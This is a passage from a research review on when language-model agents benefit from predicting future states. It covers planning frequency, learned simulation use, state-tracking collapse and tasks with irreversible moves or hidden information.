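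| Agent | When it plans | Score | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained (Crafter) | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| | Every fourth step | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained (Crafter) | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |
| Deng and colleagues' 30B model | When it chooses | 66.6% | 4,925 |
| | Every turn | 65.2% | 5,451 |

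In Crafter, planning at every step used 69 times as many tokens as never planning and scored almost the same. Paglieri and colleagues think frequent replanning makes an agent unstable. When agents searched for a target in a partly hidden network, the one that planned at every step turned back most often. The best planning frequency varied with the model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better on the network task without planning than with frequent planning.

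The other experiment gives weaker support for skipping plans. Deng and colleagues' agent saved about 10% of its tokens by choosing when to plan, and the 1.4-point difference in score amounts to about 14 of 990 attempts. The agent still planned on more than four fifths of its turns. Reinforcement learning barely changed that share, but it raised the proportion of turns with plans of at least two steps from 5.3% to 14.9%.

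Deng and colleagues also replaced the sequence of actions and predicted states in the training plans with ordinary text, and the score again fell from 66.6% to 65.2%. This is one of the few direct tests of predicted states against free-form plans, and the drop is small enough to be due to chance.

More detailed predictions take more compute, which is another reason to predict only a summary of search results, as Zhang and colleagues' agent does, or only whether a program will pass its tests.

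### Learning when to predict

A developer can't simply tell an agent to predict only when necessary. Paglieri and colleagues found that models given this instruction for planning tended to plan always or never. Reinforcement learning alone did not solve the problem. Their 8-billion-parameter agent scored 0.210 when it could choose whether to plan, compared with 0.274 when it never planned. The agent benefited from the choice only after fine-tuning on examples that mixed turns with and without plans.

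Agents that can call a separate simulator have the same difficulty. In *World Models Meet Language Models*, Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash questions about what would happen next in pictures of puzzles. Gemini could use a video model to simulate the outcome but often didn't, and forcing it to do so could lower its accuracy when a video looked plausible but was wrong. Requiring simulation also lowered scores in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, though probably because it used up turns.

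Rewards can lead an agent to simulate too little or too much. *Thinking with Imagination* (2026) reports that a model learning to answer spatial questions could stop using its simulator, and that a simple bonus for using it could lead to overuse. Zhou and colleagues had more success with a teacher that saw the real future during training and scored each decision to simulate, accept or reject a video. Their method beat the baseline by 10.5 points on puzzles and 10.8 on real-world scenes. The tests used single questions, so the results do not show how well an agent would make these decisions over a long task.

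### When the agent loses track of the present

An agent predicts the next state from its estimate of the current one, so even an accurate rule gives a false prediction if that estimate is wrong. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, measured what happens to that estimate as tasks grow. They built three text environments in which the agent moves objects between containers, finds its way through locked rooms, or runs software tools in the right order. They varied how many things the agent had to track and how many of those each action depended on.

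On each turn, the agent reads its written record of the state, chooses an action and states the effects it expects. After the environment responds, it updates the record. The agent does much of what the structured format requires, except that it carries its state description forward from turn to turn. Song and Cai compared the record with the true state at every step.

In the object-moving task, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with five items to track and always failed with 20 or more. A finer search put the threshold at about 14 items. The threshold was 9.8 for Llama 3 70B, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 18.9 for GPT-4o mini. Song and Cai say that stronger models have higher thresholds, but GPT-4o mini does not fit that pattern because its threshold is higher than that of the larger GPT-4o.

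They interpret the sharp drop as a limit on how much the agent can track, rather than a gradual build-up of errors. The drop alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, because compounding errors can also cause a sudden drop. Over 40 steps, if accuracy per step fell from 99% to 95%, the chance of an error-free run would fall from 67% to 13%.

The order of failures is better evidence. Among failed runs near the threshold, the record became unreliable before the first invalid action in 71% to 78% of cases, typically two steps before. In most of the rest, both happened on the same step, and the invalid action came first in at most 3% of cases. For Claude Haiku 4.5 in the object-moving task, the record's average accuracy fell from 84% three steps before the invalid action to 39% at that action. Planning therefore usually failed after state tracking did. However, an invalid action is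 only one kind of bad plan, and Song and Cai did not test whether the agent would recover if the record were corrected.

An agent close to its limit may benefit more from looking at the environment again than from making another prediction. The problem should be less severe in Sokoban, where each observation shows the whole board and the agent can write its description from scratch.

### Irreversible moves and precise contact

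The strongest evidence for predicting before acting comes from tasks where the agent sees real results only occasionally. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes Agima, a model that proposes a move, generates a picture of the result, and uses that picture to choose its next move. Agima trained on easier versions of each task than it was tested on, such as Sokoban with two boxes instead of four. In PushT, the agent has to push a block precisely into position. The table gives success rates in percent when the agent saw the real environment only once every five moves.

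| Environment | Actions only | Own predictions | Blank pictures | Latest real picture repeated | True future pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 2 | 40 | 1 | 0 | 43 |
| Pacman | 1 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 81 |
| Maze | 23 | 40 | 8 | 8 | 69 |
| PushT | 1 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 47 |

The substitutions test whether the agent uses its predictions. The same test is missing for the structured format, where it would mean editing the written prediction, and the substitutions are the closest available equivalent. Agima clearly depended on the pictures, since its success collapsed when they were blank, although part of the collapse may be because blank pictures were unfamiliar to it. In every task, true pictures raised success above the level Agima reached with its own predictions, so accuracy also mattered, most of all in Pacman.

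Prediction seems to help more when mistakes can't be undone. When the agent saw the real environment every three moves, prediction added 43 points in Sokoban but only 5 in the maze, where a wrong turn usually wastes just a few moves. Another model that output only actions scored 85% in the maze under the same conditions, well above Agima's 59%.

The main comparison is with action-only output, so it does not show that predicted pictures beat free reasoning. There is also no matching action-only score for an agent that sees the result of every move. An agent using the structured format normally gets an observation every turn, so it should gain less from predicting the next state.

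Reinforcement learning made Agima more selective about when to consider alternatives, although the reward depended only on completing the task. One version always compared two complete plans before this training, but afterwards generated a second plan only when it predicted that the first would fail. Another version increasingly tested alternatives at moves where a mistake could make the puzzle unsolvable. Both changes match the break-even rule, which favors prediction when the first choice is doubtful or a mistake would have serious consequences.

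Prediction also helped in robot manipulation, which involves contact with objects. In *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026), a robot policy proposes several sequences of movements, a world model generates a video of each outcome, and a vision-language model picks the best. Choosing among ten candidates instead of using one raised the success rate from 43.2% to 63.8%. Always picking the best candidate would have reached about 68%, so the predictions were usually good enough to find a successful candidate when there was one. *VAGEN*'s manipulation task also benefited from prediction, while its navigation task benefited more from describing the current state.

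### Hidden information

When relevant information is hidden, an agent often needs to estimate the current state instead of predicting the next one. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a driver about to change lanes. A simulator may generate futures in which the blind spot is empty and the lane change goes well, but the driver needs to know whether a car is there now. An estimate of the current state would show that the driver doesn't know this and should look first.

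*ParallelWorld* (2026) makes a related point about agents that search for information. To predict what an agent will see behind a closed door, a learned world model would have to infer the very information the agent is looking for. General knowledge can still help the agent decide where to look, as when the RWML model predicted that cutlery would be on a countertop, but it can't replace the observation.

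Other people's choices are also hidden information. In Ni and colleagues' Diplomacy experiments, an agent made whole plans in a game simulated by a language model, without the opponents' orders. The plans looked more successful in the simulation than when the researchers replayed them in the real game.
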